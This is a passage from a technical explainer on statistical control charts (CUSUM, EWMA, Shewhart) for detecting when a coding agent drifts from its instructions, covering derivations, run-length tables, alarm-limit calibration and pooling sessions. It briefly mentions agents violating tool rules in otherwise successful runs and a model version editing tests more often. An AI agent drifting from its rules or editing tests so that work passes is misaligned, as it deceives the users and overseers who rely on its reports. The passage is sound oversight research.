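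The EWMA is in the same units as the drift score, so a user can read it as an estimate of the agent's current level. It also has some inertia. If an agent scores unusually well just before it starts to drift, the average begins above normal and has further to fall to reach the lower control limit.

### The CUSUM chart

The CUSUM also carries the past forward, but it discards any credit from good scores. For a downward shift in the score, it is

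Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + dₜ − k), starting from C₀ = 0,

and it raises an alarm as soon as Cₜ reaches h. The allowance k and the alarm limit h are both in standard deviations. Replacing dₜ with −dₜ gives the upward version, and a two-sided chart runs both.

Without drift, the allowance lowers the sum by k per step on average, so the sum stays near zero. After a drift of δ standard deviations, the sum changes by δ − k per step on average, so it climbs steadily if δ is larger than k.

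Restarting the sum at zero keeps good work early in a long session from delaying the detection of later drift. Suppose k = 0.5 and the agent follows its instructions for 200 steps. Without the restart, the sum would be about −100, and a drift of one standard deviation would need about another 200 steps just to bring it back to zero.

The following eleven scores come from a process with a normal mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The CUSUM uses k = 0.5 and h = 5, and the EWMA uses λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938.

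| Step | Score | dₜ | dₜ − k | CUSUM | EWMA | Lower EWMA limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.904 | 0.841 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.899 | 0.825 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.881 | 0.816 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.861 | 0.811 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.857 | 0.807 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.837 | 0.805 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.830 | 0.804 |
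| 8 | 0.79 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.822 | 0.803 |
| 9 | 0.77 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.812 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 0.813 | 0.803 |
| 11 | 0.77 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 0.805 | 0.802 |

The CUSUM passes 5 and raises an alarm at the eleventh score. The Shewhart chart raises no alarm, because even the lowest score, 0.76, is far above its limit of 0.60. The EWMA just misses its limit at the eleventh score, but a twelfth score of 0.79 or less would make it cross. In the textbook chapter's example, though, the EWMA raises its alarm two values before the CUSUM, so a single series isn't enough to rank the two charts.

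A CUSUM also gives rough estimates of when the shift began and how large it is. The sum was last zero at step 2, so the estimated start is step 3. If N is the number of steps since that zero, the estimated new mean is μ − σ(k + Cₜ/N). Here that is 0.90 − 0.10 × (0.5 + 5.1/9) = 0.793, which is the average of the last nine scores. The estimated start can be too early. In the chapter's example, the mean changes at the eighth value but the sum was last zero at the first, so the calculation includes six normal values and underestimates the shift.

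### Deriving the CUSUM from a likelihood ratio

Page's sum may look like an improvised rule, but it follows from asking, at every step, how much better "the agent has drifted" explains the recent scores than "nothing has changed". Let f₀ be the distribution of dₜ in normal work and f₁ its distribution after drift. The log-likelihood ratio of one score is

ℓₜ = ln( f₁(dₜ) ÷ f₀(dₜ) )

It is positive if the score is more probable under drift and negative if it is more probable in normal work. For two normal distributions with means δ and 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the constants cancel:

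ℓₜ = −(dₜ − δ)²/2 + dₜ²/2 = δdₜ − δ²/2 = δ(dₜ − δ/2)

Because the scores are independent, the evidence from several steps is the sum of their log-likelihood ratios. If drift began right after step j, the total evidence for it at step t is ℓⱼ₊₁ + … + ℓₜ. Nobody knows j, so the method tries every possible starting point and keeps the largest total, with a total of zero for the possibility that drift has not begun. As Xie and colleagues explain, this amounts to using the maximum-likelihood estimate of the starting point. There is no need to recompute all the totals at each step, since the largest one obeys a simple recursion:

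Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ)

Dividing Wₜ by δ gives the CUSUM above, with k = δ/2 and h equal to the limit on Wₜ divided by δ. The allowance k is half the target shift because the two normal curves cross halfway between their means, which is where a score changes from evidence against drift to evidence for it.

With k at the midpoint, δ/2, the sum falls by an average of δ/2 per step in normal work and rises at the same average rate after the target shift. Nie and Yue (2026), in *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features*, note that the midpoint makes the smaller of these two rates as large as possible. A smaller allowance would let the sum rise more easily in normal work, and a larger one would slow its rise after drift.

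In the example, δ is 1, so the CUSUM and Wₜ are the same number. The final value of 5.1 means the last nine scores are about 164 (e⁵·¹) times as probable under a drift of one standard deviation as under normal work. This ratio overstates the evidence for drift, because the starting point is chosen to make it as large as possible.

### Pass/fail scores

A script that checks whether an edit obeyed a rule returns a pass or a fail, which is nothing like a normal distribution. The likelihood ratio still works. Let q₀ be the failure rate in normal work and q₁ the failure rate under the drift one wants to detect. Each result then adds one of two fixed amounts to the sum:

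- a failure adds ln(q₁/q₀), which is positive
- a pass adds ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)), which is negative

For a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 25%, a failure adds 1.61 to the sum and a pass subtracts 0.24, so it takes almost seven passes to offset one failure. The sum restarts at zero as before.

*Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of giving failures and passes equal weight in agents that reuse stored solutions rather than reasoning afresh. A stored solution can go stale when the facts behind it change, and many systems decide whether to keep it by counting its passes and failures. The paper proves that any such counter with a restart at zero is a CUSUM for some particular change, whether or not its designer had one in mind. If the failure rate starts at 5%, a counter that adds 1 for each failure and subtracts 1 for each pass is the right detector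 for a jump to 95%.

A symmetric counter, which adds 1 for each failure and subtracts 1 for each success, is slow to detect a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 25%. The sum still tends to fall, because its average change per use is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. With weights of +7 and −1, the average change is +1. In exact calculations with a false alarm about once in 160,000 uses, the weighted rule took 41 uses to detect the rise and was 5.7 times as fast as the symmetric one. With a false alarm once in 3 million uses, it took 54 uses and was 13 times as fast.

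Some real systems don't restart their counters at zero either. In a test on a stream of questions about edited facts, counters modelled on two such systems, ExpeL and ACE, left about half of 156 stale solutions in use at the end, while a likelihood-ratio rule left 2%. The test covered stored answers, not drifting coding agents, but a monitor that only counts broken and obeyed rules would have the same weakness.

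Pass/fail results may also carry less information than a finely graded score. After a rise from 5% to 25%, each result adds an average of about 0.23 to the log-likelihood ratio. A normally distributed score that has shifted by one standard deviation adds an average of 0.5, so when false alarms are rare, detecting the shift takes fewer than half as many steps at the same false-alarm rate.

### Average run lengths

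The textbook chapter gives average run lengths, the average number of steps to an alarm, for two-sided versions of all three charts. The first row has no shift, so any alarm is false, and the other rows have a shift present from the start.

| Shift in standard deviations | Shewhart, limits at 3 | EWMA, λ = 0.4, L = 2.959 | EWMA, λ = 0.2, L = 2.938 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370.4 | 370.4 | 465.5 | 465.4 |
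| 0.5 | 155.2 | 58.5 | 40.4 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 12.7 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 10 steps, compared with 44 for the Shewhart chart, and it also raises fewer false alarms. Widening the Shewhart limits to about 3.07 standard deviations would equalize the false-alarm rates but increase the Shewhart chart's detection time to about 52 steps. The Shewhart chart detects a shift of three standard deviations faster than the CUSUM, but only by about half a step.

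The choice between a CUSUM and an EWMA matters far less. With λ = 0.2, the two perform almost equally over this range. With λ = 0.4, the EWMA detects large shifts as fast as the Shewhart chart and is still much better at detecting small ones. The chapter also mentions the common practice of running a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM side by side. Together they catch both small and large shifts, but both produce false alarms.

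A drift monitor needs only the downward half of a two-sided chart. Dropping the upward half roughly doubles the average run length before a false alarm and leaves the delay in detecting a downward shift of one standard deviation almost unchanged. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (Lau and Gandy, 2012) gives an average run length of about 930 steps for a one-sided CUSUM equivalent to k = 0.5 and h = 5. The figure for a one-sided Shewhart chart is about 741. Whether 930 steps is long enough depends on how long the sessions are and how disruptive a false alarm is.

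After correcting an agent in response to an alarm, a user may want to find out quickly if the correction didn't work. Lucas and Crosier proposed restarting the CUSUM at h/2 instead of zero. According to the textbook chapter, this head start cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 steps to 6.4, while the two-sided in-control average run length falls only from 465 to 430. In the eleven-score example, starting at 2.5 would have triggered the alarm at step 9 instead of step 11.

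### The optimality of the CUSUM

Two theorems compare the CUSUM with every possible rule for raising an alarm, not just the charts in a table. The delay depends on when drift starts and on the scores before it. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) points out that, among rules with a given average run length, none has the shortest expected delay for every starting point. The theorems therefore need a single measure of delay.

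Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, solved this by considering the worst case. Suppose that drift begins after step ν. Given the scores up to that step, one can work out the expected number of further steps until the alarm, counting zero if the chart has already raised one. The worst-case delay is this number for the most unfavourable history and the most unfavourable ν:

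worst-case delay = sup over ν of ess sup E_ν[ (T − ν)⁺ | S₁, …, S_ν ]

T is the step at which the chart raises its alarm, and E_ν is the expectation when drift begins after step ν. The superscript plus replaces negative values with zero, and "ess sup" means the largest value over all histories, apart from those with zero probability. The expectation averages over the scores after drift begins, so an unlucky run of high scores in that period can make an individual delay much longer than the worst-case delay.

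A CUSUM takes longest to detect drift when its sum is at zero as the drift begins. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) notes that the worst-case delay is the same for every change point ν, so the delay only needs to be calculated for a chart that starts at zero with drift present from the first score. The run-length table uses this calculation for the CUSUM. In a real session, the sum will often be a little above zero when drift starts, which shortens the delay.

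Lorden proved an asymptotic result. Let γ be the required average run length, and let I be the average log-likelihood ratio per step after drift begins, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀. As γ grows without limit, the smallest worst-case delay that any rule can achieve is

(ln γ ÷ I) × (1 + a term that tends to zero)

and the CUSUM achieves it. The proof, which Bartroff and Tartakovsky set out, treats the CUSUM as a collection of tests, with a new one starting at every step. Each test adds up log-likelihood ratios from its own starting point and stops if the total reaches ln γ. In normal work, any single test has a probability of at most 1/γ of ever getting that far. Lorden showed that the first alarm from the whole collection must then take at least γ steps on average. Once drift has begun, the test that started with it gains I per step on average and needs about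 ln γ ÷ I steps.

The delay grows only with the logarithm of the average run length, because reaching the limit h by chance becomes exponentially rarer as h rises, while a drifting score climbs towards it at a constant speed. For normal scores I = δ²/2, so with a shift of one standard deviation each extra unit of h adds about two steps of delay. In a one-sided chart with k = 0.5, raising h from 5 to 6 lengthens the average run length from 931 steps to 2,553 and the delay from 10.4 steps to 12.4.

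The formula predicts this growth much better than it predicts the delay itself. For an average run length of 931 steps, it gives a delay of 13.7 steps, while the true delay is 10.4. The bound from Lorden's proof is also loose at this scale. With h = 5 and a target shift of one standard deviation, the bound on the average run length is at least e⁵, or about 148 steps, which is less than a sixth of the actual 931.

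Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, removed the need for γ to be large. For any γ of at least 1, if the limit of the likelihood-ratio CUSUM is set so that its average run length is exactly γ, no other rule with an average run length of at least γ has a smaller worst-case delay. Strictly, the theorem concerns a version in which the sum may drop below zero for one step before it resets, but this version raises its alarms at the same steps as the standard one for any limit above zero. Ritov (1990), in *Decision Theoretic Optimality of the Cusum Procedure*, gave a second proof by showing that the CUSUM is also the best choice under a certain random mechanism for when the change occurs.

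Both theorems assume that the scores are independent, that they follow f₀ before a single change and f₁ after it, and that both distributions are known. A coding agent's scores may violate all of these assumptions. Nobody knows beforehand how far a drifting agent's score will fall, and Nie and Yue state that without full knowledge of the distributions, the log-likelihood ratio cannot be computed directly and the optimality result no longer applies.

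An agent may also drift and then correct itself. Lau and Gandy extended Moustakides' result to scores that switch repeatedly between two known distributions. Their CUSUM keeps running after an alarm and has an upper boundary as well as a lower one at zero. Without the upper boundary, a long drift could push the sum so high that it stayed above the alarm limit long after the agent recovered.

Whether the CUSUM is optimal also depends on the criterion. Xie and colleagues call Lorden's measure pessimistic because it assumes the worst history. Pollak proposed averaging over histories in which the chart has not yet raised an alarm, then taking the worst starting point for the change. By that measure, the CUSUM is still optimal to a first approximation, but variants of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure come closer to the optimum. That procedure adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting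 points, whereas the CUSUM keeps only the largest. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report a comparison in which the CUSUM was faster at detecting early changes and Shiryaev–Roberts was faster at detecting late ones.

For a monitor of coding agents, the quantity I may matter more than any of these refinements. Since I = δ²/2, halving the noise in the drift score doubles δ and quadruples I. If the chart is tuned to the new δ and alarms are rare, this cuts the delay to about a quarter. Switching to another chart cannot match that, because the CUSUM is already the best available under these assumptions.

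### When the real shift is smaller than the allowance

A CUSUM chart with k = 0.5 is tuned to a shift of one standard deviation, but the real shift, δ, may be smaller. The sum moves by δ − k per step on average, so when δ is below k, it tends back to zero even though the agent has drifted. An alarm then requires a chance run of low scores, just as a false alarm does.

The figures for a one-sided chart with k = 0.5 show how differently the delay responds to the alarm limit in each case:

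| Shift in standard deviations | h = 4 | h = 5 | h = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 335 | 931 | 2,553 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 142 | 251 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 38 | 51 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 12.4 |

Zhou and colleagues prove a theorem that describes all three patterns for counters with bounded scores. If the sum rises on average after the change, the delay grows with ln A, where A is the average run length. If the sum stays level on average, the delay grows with the square of ln A. If it falls on average, the delay grows as a power of A. For their symmetric counter and a failure rate that rises from 5% to 25%, the exponent is 0.373.

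For normal scores, the same calculation shows that when the shift δ is less than the allowance k and h is large, the delay grows roughly as L^(1 − δ/k), where L is the average run length before a false alarm. With a shift of 0.25 and an allowance of 0.5, the delay grows roughly as the square root of L. It remains shorter than the wait for a false alarm, but the two become equal as the shift shrinks to zero. A CUSUM also loses its favourable trade-off between delay and false alarms when the shift is this small. Raising h from 4 to 6 adds four steps of delay for a shift of one standard deviation, but 174 steps for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation.

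The size of a shift in standard deviations depends on the number of rules and the noise. With 13 equally weighted rules, one lasting violation lowers the score by about 0.077. If the standard deviation is 0.10, that is a shift of 0.77 standard deviations, and a CUSUM chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 takes about 17 steps to signal. If the standard deviation is 0.20, the shift is only 0.38 standard deviations, which is below the allowance k. The average delay is then between 38 and 142 steps, and many sessions would end before the alarm.

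Setting the allowance k too small does much less harm than setting it too large. A one-sided chart with k = 0.25 and h = 8 detects a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in 84 steps on average, compared with 142 for k = 0.5 and h = 5. For a shift of one standard deviation, it takes 11.4 steps instead of 10.4. The smaller allowance has a slight advantage in this comparison because its average run length with no shift is 737 steps rather than 931, but k should still be half the smallest shift that the user considers worth an interruption, rather than half the most likely shift. Zhou and colleagues reach the same conclusion for pass/fail scores. They find that if the failure rate after a change could lie anywhere in a range, tuning the weights to the lower end gives the best worst-case performance to a first approximation.

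Another solution, which Lorden also analysed, is a CUSUM that searches over every possible size of shift as well as every possible starting point, so the size need not be fixed in advance. For a downward shift in normal scores, if D is the sum of dₜ over the last n steps and is positive, the evidence for a drift that began n steps ago is D²/(2n). The chart uses the largest such value over all n. At the end of the eleven-score example this gives 9.6²/18 = 5.12, barely more than the ordinary CUSUM's 5.1, because the scores had fallen by almost exactly the one standard deviation that the ordinary CUSUM was designed to detect.

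Lorden proved that this chart, with a lower bound on the size of shift it considers, achieves the best possible detection delay to a first approximation, whatever the size of the real shift. The search makes high values more likely to occur by chance, so the alarm limit has to be higher for the same average run length. The chart also has no simple recursion and must keep a total for every possible starting point. This was a serious burden when inspectors worked by hand, but a 300-step session needs at most 300 short calculations per step, which is negligible compared with the computation needed to run the agent.

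## Setting the alarm limit: false alarms against delay

Without drift, the one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 has an average run length of about 930 steps, but it would still raise a false alarm in about 35% of 400-step sessions. Before choosing h, a user has to decide whether to control the average run length or the share of drift-free sessions that raise an alarm.

### Three false-alarm targets

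Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, lists three common targets. Let T be the step of the first alarm, and let the subscript ∞ mean that drift never begins:

- a minimum average run length: E∞[T] ≥ γ
- a maximum false-alarm probability over a session of n steps: P∞(T ≤ n) ≤ α
- a maximum false-alarm probability over an unlimited stream: P∞(T < ∞) ≤ α

The average run length suits a production line that runs all year. If the inspector restarts the chart after each alarm, the reciprocal of the average run length is the long-run rate of false alarms, as Xie and colleagues note. The average run length is much less informative about a single session. Song gives the example of a chart with a 1/γ chance of a false alarm at every step. Its average run length is γ, but the chart is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. If a session lasts γ steps, the chart raises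 a false alarm in about 63% of drift-free sessions.

Capping the false-alarm probability over an unlimited stream is the strictest target. A chart that meets it has some chance of never raising a false alarm, so its average run length is infinite, and it meets the other two targets automatically. However, it detects late drift more slowly, because it has to divide a finite false-alarm probability among infinitely many possible starting points and so needs stronger evidence for the later ones. An ordinary CUSUM with a fixed limit can't meet this target with normal scores. The limit has to rise over time, or the monitor has to use a different kind of evidence, such as the e-processes described in a later section.

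The change-detection software package *gridcp* (Moen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) raises the alarm limit in proportion to log t + √(log t). With the limit set for a 5% false-alarm probability over 100 observations, the false-alarm rate stayed close to 5% on simulated streams of 10,000 observations.

A coding session ends, though, so there is no need to guard against false alarms after that. As Moen and colleagues remark, no real data stream is infinite, and the calibration only has to cover the intended period of use. Capping the probability of a false alarm during the session does this, and it also matches what the user experiences, which is whether a needless interruption occurs. Medical statisticians use the same target, which *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* (2024) calls the in-control hitting probability.

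Monitors for language-model agents also use this target. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether an agent's run is about to fail. Its target false-alarm rate is 10%, measured as the share of successful runs that trigger an alert.

### Working out the limit for a 400-step session

Converting an average run length into a session's false-alarm probability requires the distribution of the time to a false alarm. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that, for a broad class of charts, this distribution approaches an exponential as the alarm limit rises. A CUSUM repeatedly returns to zero and starts again, so its chance of a false alarm over the next few steps hardly depends on how long it has been running. In Moen and colleagues' simulations, the exponential curve fitted well for average run lengths of 100 and 1,000, but visibly less well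 for 10.

If L is the average run length, the probability of at least one false alarm in n steps is therefore about

1 − e^(−n/L)

For n = 400 and L = 930, the chance of at least one false alarm during the session is 35%. Reducing it to 5% requires L = −400 ÷ ln(0.95), or about 7,800 steps, 19.5 times the length of the session.

The next step is to find the h that gives this run length. David Siegmund's approximation, which Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives for a CUSUM of independent normal scores, is

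L ≈ (e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) ÷ (2k²), where b = h + 1.166

The sum moves in jumps and usually passes the limit instead of landing on it, and the 1.166 corrects for this. For k = 0.5 and h between 4 and 6, the formula is within about 1% of the exact run lengths in the previous section. Solving it for L = 7,800 gives h ≈ 7.1.

The same formula, with k − δ in place of k, gives the average delay after a shift of δ standard deviations. When δ equals k, it reduces to b². Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, checked the approximation by simulation on a chart that reduces to this case. For shifts of 0.5 and 1 standard deviations, the formula gave delays of 21.72 and 7.34 steps, and the simulation gave 21.67 and 7.31.

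The table shows the results of both formulas for a one-sided chart with k = 0.5 and a 400-step session. The delays are for drift that begins when the sum is at zero.

| Session false-alarm probability | Average run length | h | Delay, shift of 1 SD | Delay, shift of 0.5 SD | Delay, shift of 0.25 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 930 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 38 | 142 |
| 20% | 1,790 | 5.6 | 11.6 | 46 | 205 |
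| 10% | 3,800 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 57 | 311 |
| 5% | 7,800 | 7.1 | 14.5 | 68 | 459 |
| 1% | 39,800 | 8.7 | 17.8 | 98 | 1,081 |

For a shift of one standard deviation, reducing the false-alarm probability from 35% to 5% adds only about four steps of delay. Reducing it further to 1% adds about three more. Under these ideal assumptions, there is little reason to accept a 35% false-alarm probability if each false alarm interrupts the user.

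Shifts smaller than the allowance k take much longer to detect at the same false-alarm probability. At 5%, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation takes 459 steps to detect on average, which is longer than the session. Lowering k to 0.25 and setting the alarm limit h to about 12.6 keeps the false-alarm probability at 5% and cuts this delay to 190 steps. The delay for a shift of one standard deviation rises only from 14.5 to 17.5 steps.

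The limit also depends on the length of the session, which nobody knows at the start. With h = 7.1, a 100-step session has a 1.3% chance of a false alarm and a 1,000-step session has a 12% chance. Planning for a long session adds little delay. A limit of about 8.0 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% over 1,000 steps and raises the delay for a shift of one standard deviation to 16.4 steps.

For the same protection against false alarms, a Shewhart chart takes far longer to detect a shift. Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Statistical process control via p-values*, use the fact that if the chance of a false alarm at each step is at most p, the chance of one within n steps is at most np, however strongly the steps depend on one another. To keep that chance to 5% over 400 steps, p has to be 0.000125, which puts a one-sided limit at 3.66 standard deviations for normally distributed scores. A shift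 of one standard deviation then takes about 260 steps to detect on average.

### When few sessions drift

If drift is rare, most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm probability is low. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sessions drift and the chart catches 80 of them. With a false-alarm probability of 35%, 315 of the 900 drift-free sessions also raise an alarm, so only 80 of 395 alarms, or 20%, come from sessions that drifted. At 5%, there are 45 false alarms, and the share rises to 64%.

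In general, if a share π of sessions drift, the chart catches a share c of them, and α is the session false-alarm probability, then the share of alarms that are real is

πc ÷ (πc + (1 − π)α)

The table keeps c at 80% and varies the other two quantities.

| Sessions that drift | α = 35% | α = 5% | α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 25% | 62% |
| 10% | 20% | 64% | 90% |
| 20% | 36% | 80% | 95% |

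The bottom row is close to the rates Wink's classifiers found at Meta, but those figures also include passing slips, so a chart for lasting drift is probably closer to the upper rows. A higher limit also misses more drift, so the catch rate won't stay at exactly 80%. The loss should be small for a shift of one standard deviation, because four extra steps of delay matter only if drift begins near the end of the session.

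The share of alarms that are correct depends strongly on how common the problem is. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (Shauly-Aharonov, Pollak and Plakht, 2016) looked for changes in the potassium readings of 195 people in hospital after a heart attack. The method raised an alarm for about 80% of those who died and about 40% of those who survived. Since 88 of the patients died, about 62% of the alarms were correct. At the same alarm rates, only about 18% would have been correct if a tenth of the patients had died.

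With its false-alarm rate capped at 10%, Huang and colleagues' agent monitor caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. If one run in ten failed, between 38% and 51% of its alerts would be correct.

### Limits from recorded sessions

The value h = 7.1 is right only for independent normal scores with a known mean and standard deviation. False alarms are more common if the scores have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values occur more often than in a normal distribution. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) tests a formula that uses the variance of the reference data to set CUSUM limits. The formula met its target run length in 113 of 135 configurations. In the worst case, the actual run length was a fifth of the target. The same shortfall in the 400-step example would raise the session false-alarm probability from 5% to 23%.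 A correction for heavy tails met the target in 128 configurations but increased the detection delay.

Errors in the reference mean have a similar effect. If the user overestimates the normal score by 0.1 standard deviations, every step adds 0.1 too much to the CUSUM, as though k were 0.4 instead of 0.5. With h = 7.1, this raises the false-alarm probability over 400 steps from 5% to about 16%. Errors of this size are common, because the standard error of a mean from 100 independent steps is 0.1 standard deviations. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) resamples the reference data to find how much to adjust the limit for such errors.

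A more direct method sets the limit from whole recorded sessions. The user runs the chart without a limit on sessions believed free of drift and records the highest value the CUSUM reaches in each. The limit h is the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed. This method does not assume a normal distribution, and because it keeps each session intact, it accounts for dependence between the steps within a session. Moen and colleagues follow the same procedure with simulated or resampled streams.

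Alarm limits have to be calibrated on whole sessions. Song simulated sequences of 120 observations and set limits for a test at one fixed position, where the false-alarm rate was about 5%. When the test searched many positions with the same limits, the rate rose to between 30% and 51%. *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, reports a similar problem. Limits set from single windows of data missed the target for false abstentions on test engines, while limits set from whole trajectories met it for every monitor.

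ConfGuard's method requires at least 19 reference trajectories. A minimum like this follows from assuming that the 19 recorded sessions and the next one are interchangeable. Each of the 20 is then equally likely to have the highest maximum, so setting h at the highest of the 19 recorded maxima gives the next session a false-alarm probability of at most 5%. But this probability is an average over all possible sets of 19 sessions, and a set with unusually low maxima gives a limit that is too low.

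Checking the result takes more data. Şenol (2026) points out in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* that if a chart raises no alarm in n drift-free sessions, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That bound is 22% for 12 sessions, and lowering it to 5% takes 59 new sessions without an alarm.

An alarm limit set on one kind of work may not suit another. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) aims for alarms in about 5% of healthy trajectories. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, this required a limit of h = 11.4, which gave alarms in 3 of 62 trajectories. On Omni-MATH, with the same score weights and CUSUM formula, it required h = 47.7, which gave alarms in 14 of 299. A coding agent's limit set on small bug fixes could be just as unsuitable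 for a large refactoring.

A limit set from recorded sessions also depends on good evidence that those sessions are free of drift, and a successful outcome isn't enough. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful runs on a retail benchmark against five rules for using tools and found violations in 21 of them. If a user chose reference sessions by success alone, some real drift would count as normal and raise the limit.

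### The smallest drop that one window can reveal

Suppose the chart shows the success rate over the last W pass/fail checks, and the rate is normally p₀. Şenol derives how far the rate must fall before the chart can detect the drop reliably. The derivation allows for pooling m sessions, so the window contains n = mW results, which Şenol treats as independent.

Suppose the success rate falls by Δ, from p₀ to p₁ = p₀ − Δ. The standard deviation of a single result is σ₀ = √(p₀(1 − p₀)) before the drop and σ₁ = √(p₁(1 − p₁)) after it. The average of n results is approximately normal, with a standard deviation of σ₀/√n before the drop and σ₁/√n after it.

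If z_q is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability q, a false-alarm probability of α requires an alarm whenever the average falls below

p₀ − z₁₋α σ₀/√n

After the drop, the average has to fall below this line with probability at least β. The line must therefore be at least z_β σ₁/√n above the new mean p₁. Rearranging gives

Δ ≥ (z₁₋α σ₀ + z_β σ₁) ÷ √(mW)

Because σ₁ depends on Δ, finding the smallest drop takes a few rounds of trial and error. For p₀ = 0.8, W = 20, α = 5% and β = 80%, the results are:

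| Sessions pooled | One look | 67 looks sharing the 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

With one session and a single check, the success rate has to fall from 0.80 to 0.56 for the drop to be detected. But a monitor checks many times. In Şenol's example, it checks every turn from 34 to 100 of a conversation and divides the 5% false-alarm probability equally among the 67 checks, which gives each about 0.07%. The rate then has to fall to 0.42. In a 400-step session with a check at every step from the 20th onwards, it would have to fall to about 0.38.

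Dividing the false-alarm budget equally is cautious, because neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 results and tend to raise false alarms together. But if each result tends to resemble the one before it, a window carries less information than the formula assumes. In Şenol's simulations of actual detectors, which had to respond within 33 turns, a drop had to be about 0.5 to be detected in a single session.

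The bound applies to a window average, not to a CUSUM, which can add up evidence over more than 20 steps. For a fall from 0.80 to 0.56, the average log-likelihood ratio per step, I, is 0.147. With a run length γ of 7,800, Lorden's formula, ln γ ÷ I, gives a delay of about 61 steps. A 400-step session is often long enough for a CUSUM to detect a drop that a 20-step window would usually miss, but 61 steps is a long time for an agent to work in the wrong direction.

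### Pooling sessions

In Şenol's formula, six sessions of 20 steps carry as much information as 120 steps of one session. Pooling sessions can therefore reveal a modest drop quickly if many of them share it, as might happen when a new model version starts editing tests more often or a new compaction prompt leaves out prohibitions. Each session then scores only slightly worse, but the average of 18 sessions can show a fall of 0.05 that no single session could.

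Pooling doesn't help if only one session drifts. If the success rate in one of six sessions falls by 0.24, the pooled rate falls by 0.04, well below the 0.10 drop that the pooled window can detect. Adding sessions makes this worse, because pooling m sessions divides one session's drop by m but the noise by only √m.

How the user should line up sessions depends on the problem they suspect. Şenol's formula pools results from the same turn, which suits a problem that appears at a similar stage of every session. A new model version affects sessions on the same day, whatever stage they have reached, so pooling by date makes more sense. If the user suspects compaction, they could pool results by the number of steps since the last compaction.

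A team with thousands of sessions could use a pooled chart to check a new release and a separate chart in each session to stop an individual agent. A lone developer with two or three sessions open has little data to pool.

### Several charts at once

Running several charts together raises the false-alarm rate. For the two halves of a two-sided CUSUM, Bourazas gives the rule

1/L = 1/L₁ + 1/L₂

where L is the average run length of the pair. The reciprocals are false-alarm rates, so the rates add up.

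Suppose a user gives each of the five rules in the refactoring example its own chart, with a 5% false-alarm probability per session. If the charts are independent, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Even if they are dependent, the chance is at most 25%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the total allowed false-alarm probability by the number of charts, so each of the five gets 1%. For normal scores, this raises h from 7.1 to 8.7 and the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 14.5 steps to 17.8, as shown in the earlier table.

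The correction is stricter than necessary when charts tend to raise false alarms together. This happens, for example, when a user runs the same score with several values of k, which *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* suggests when the size of the change is unknown. Moen and colleagues' package offers a less strict method for run-length targets. It finds a limit for each chart separately, then multiplies all the limits by a common factor so that the first alarm from any chart meets the overall target. The same idea works with recorded sessions. For each session, the user divides each chart's highest value by its limit and keeps the largest ratio. The common factor is the number that this largest ratio exceeds in only 5% of sessions.

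Trying several drift scores and choosing among them also counts as running several charts. If a user computes ten scores for a session and reports the one that crossed its limit, the false-alarm probability is the chance that at least one of the ten crosses its limit when there is no drift. Song therefore advises including any such choice in the calibration.

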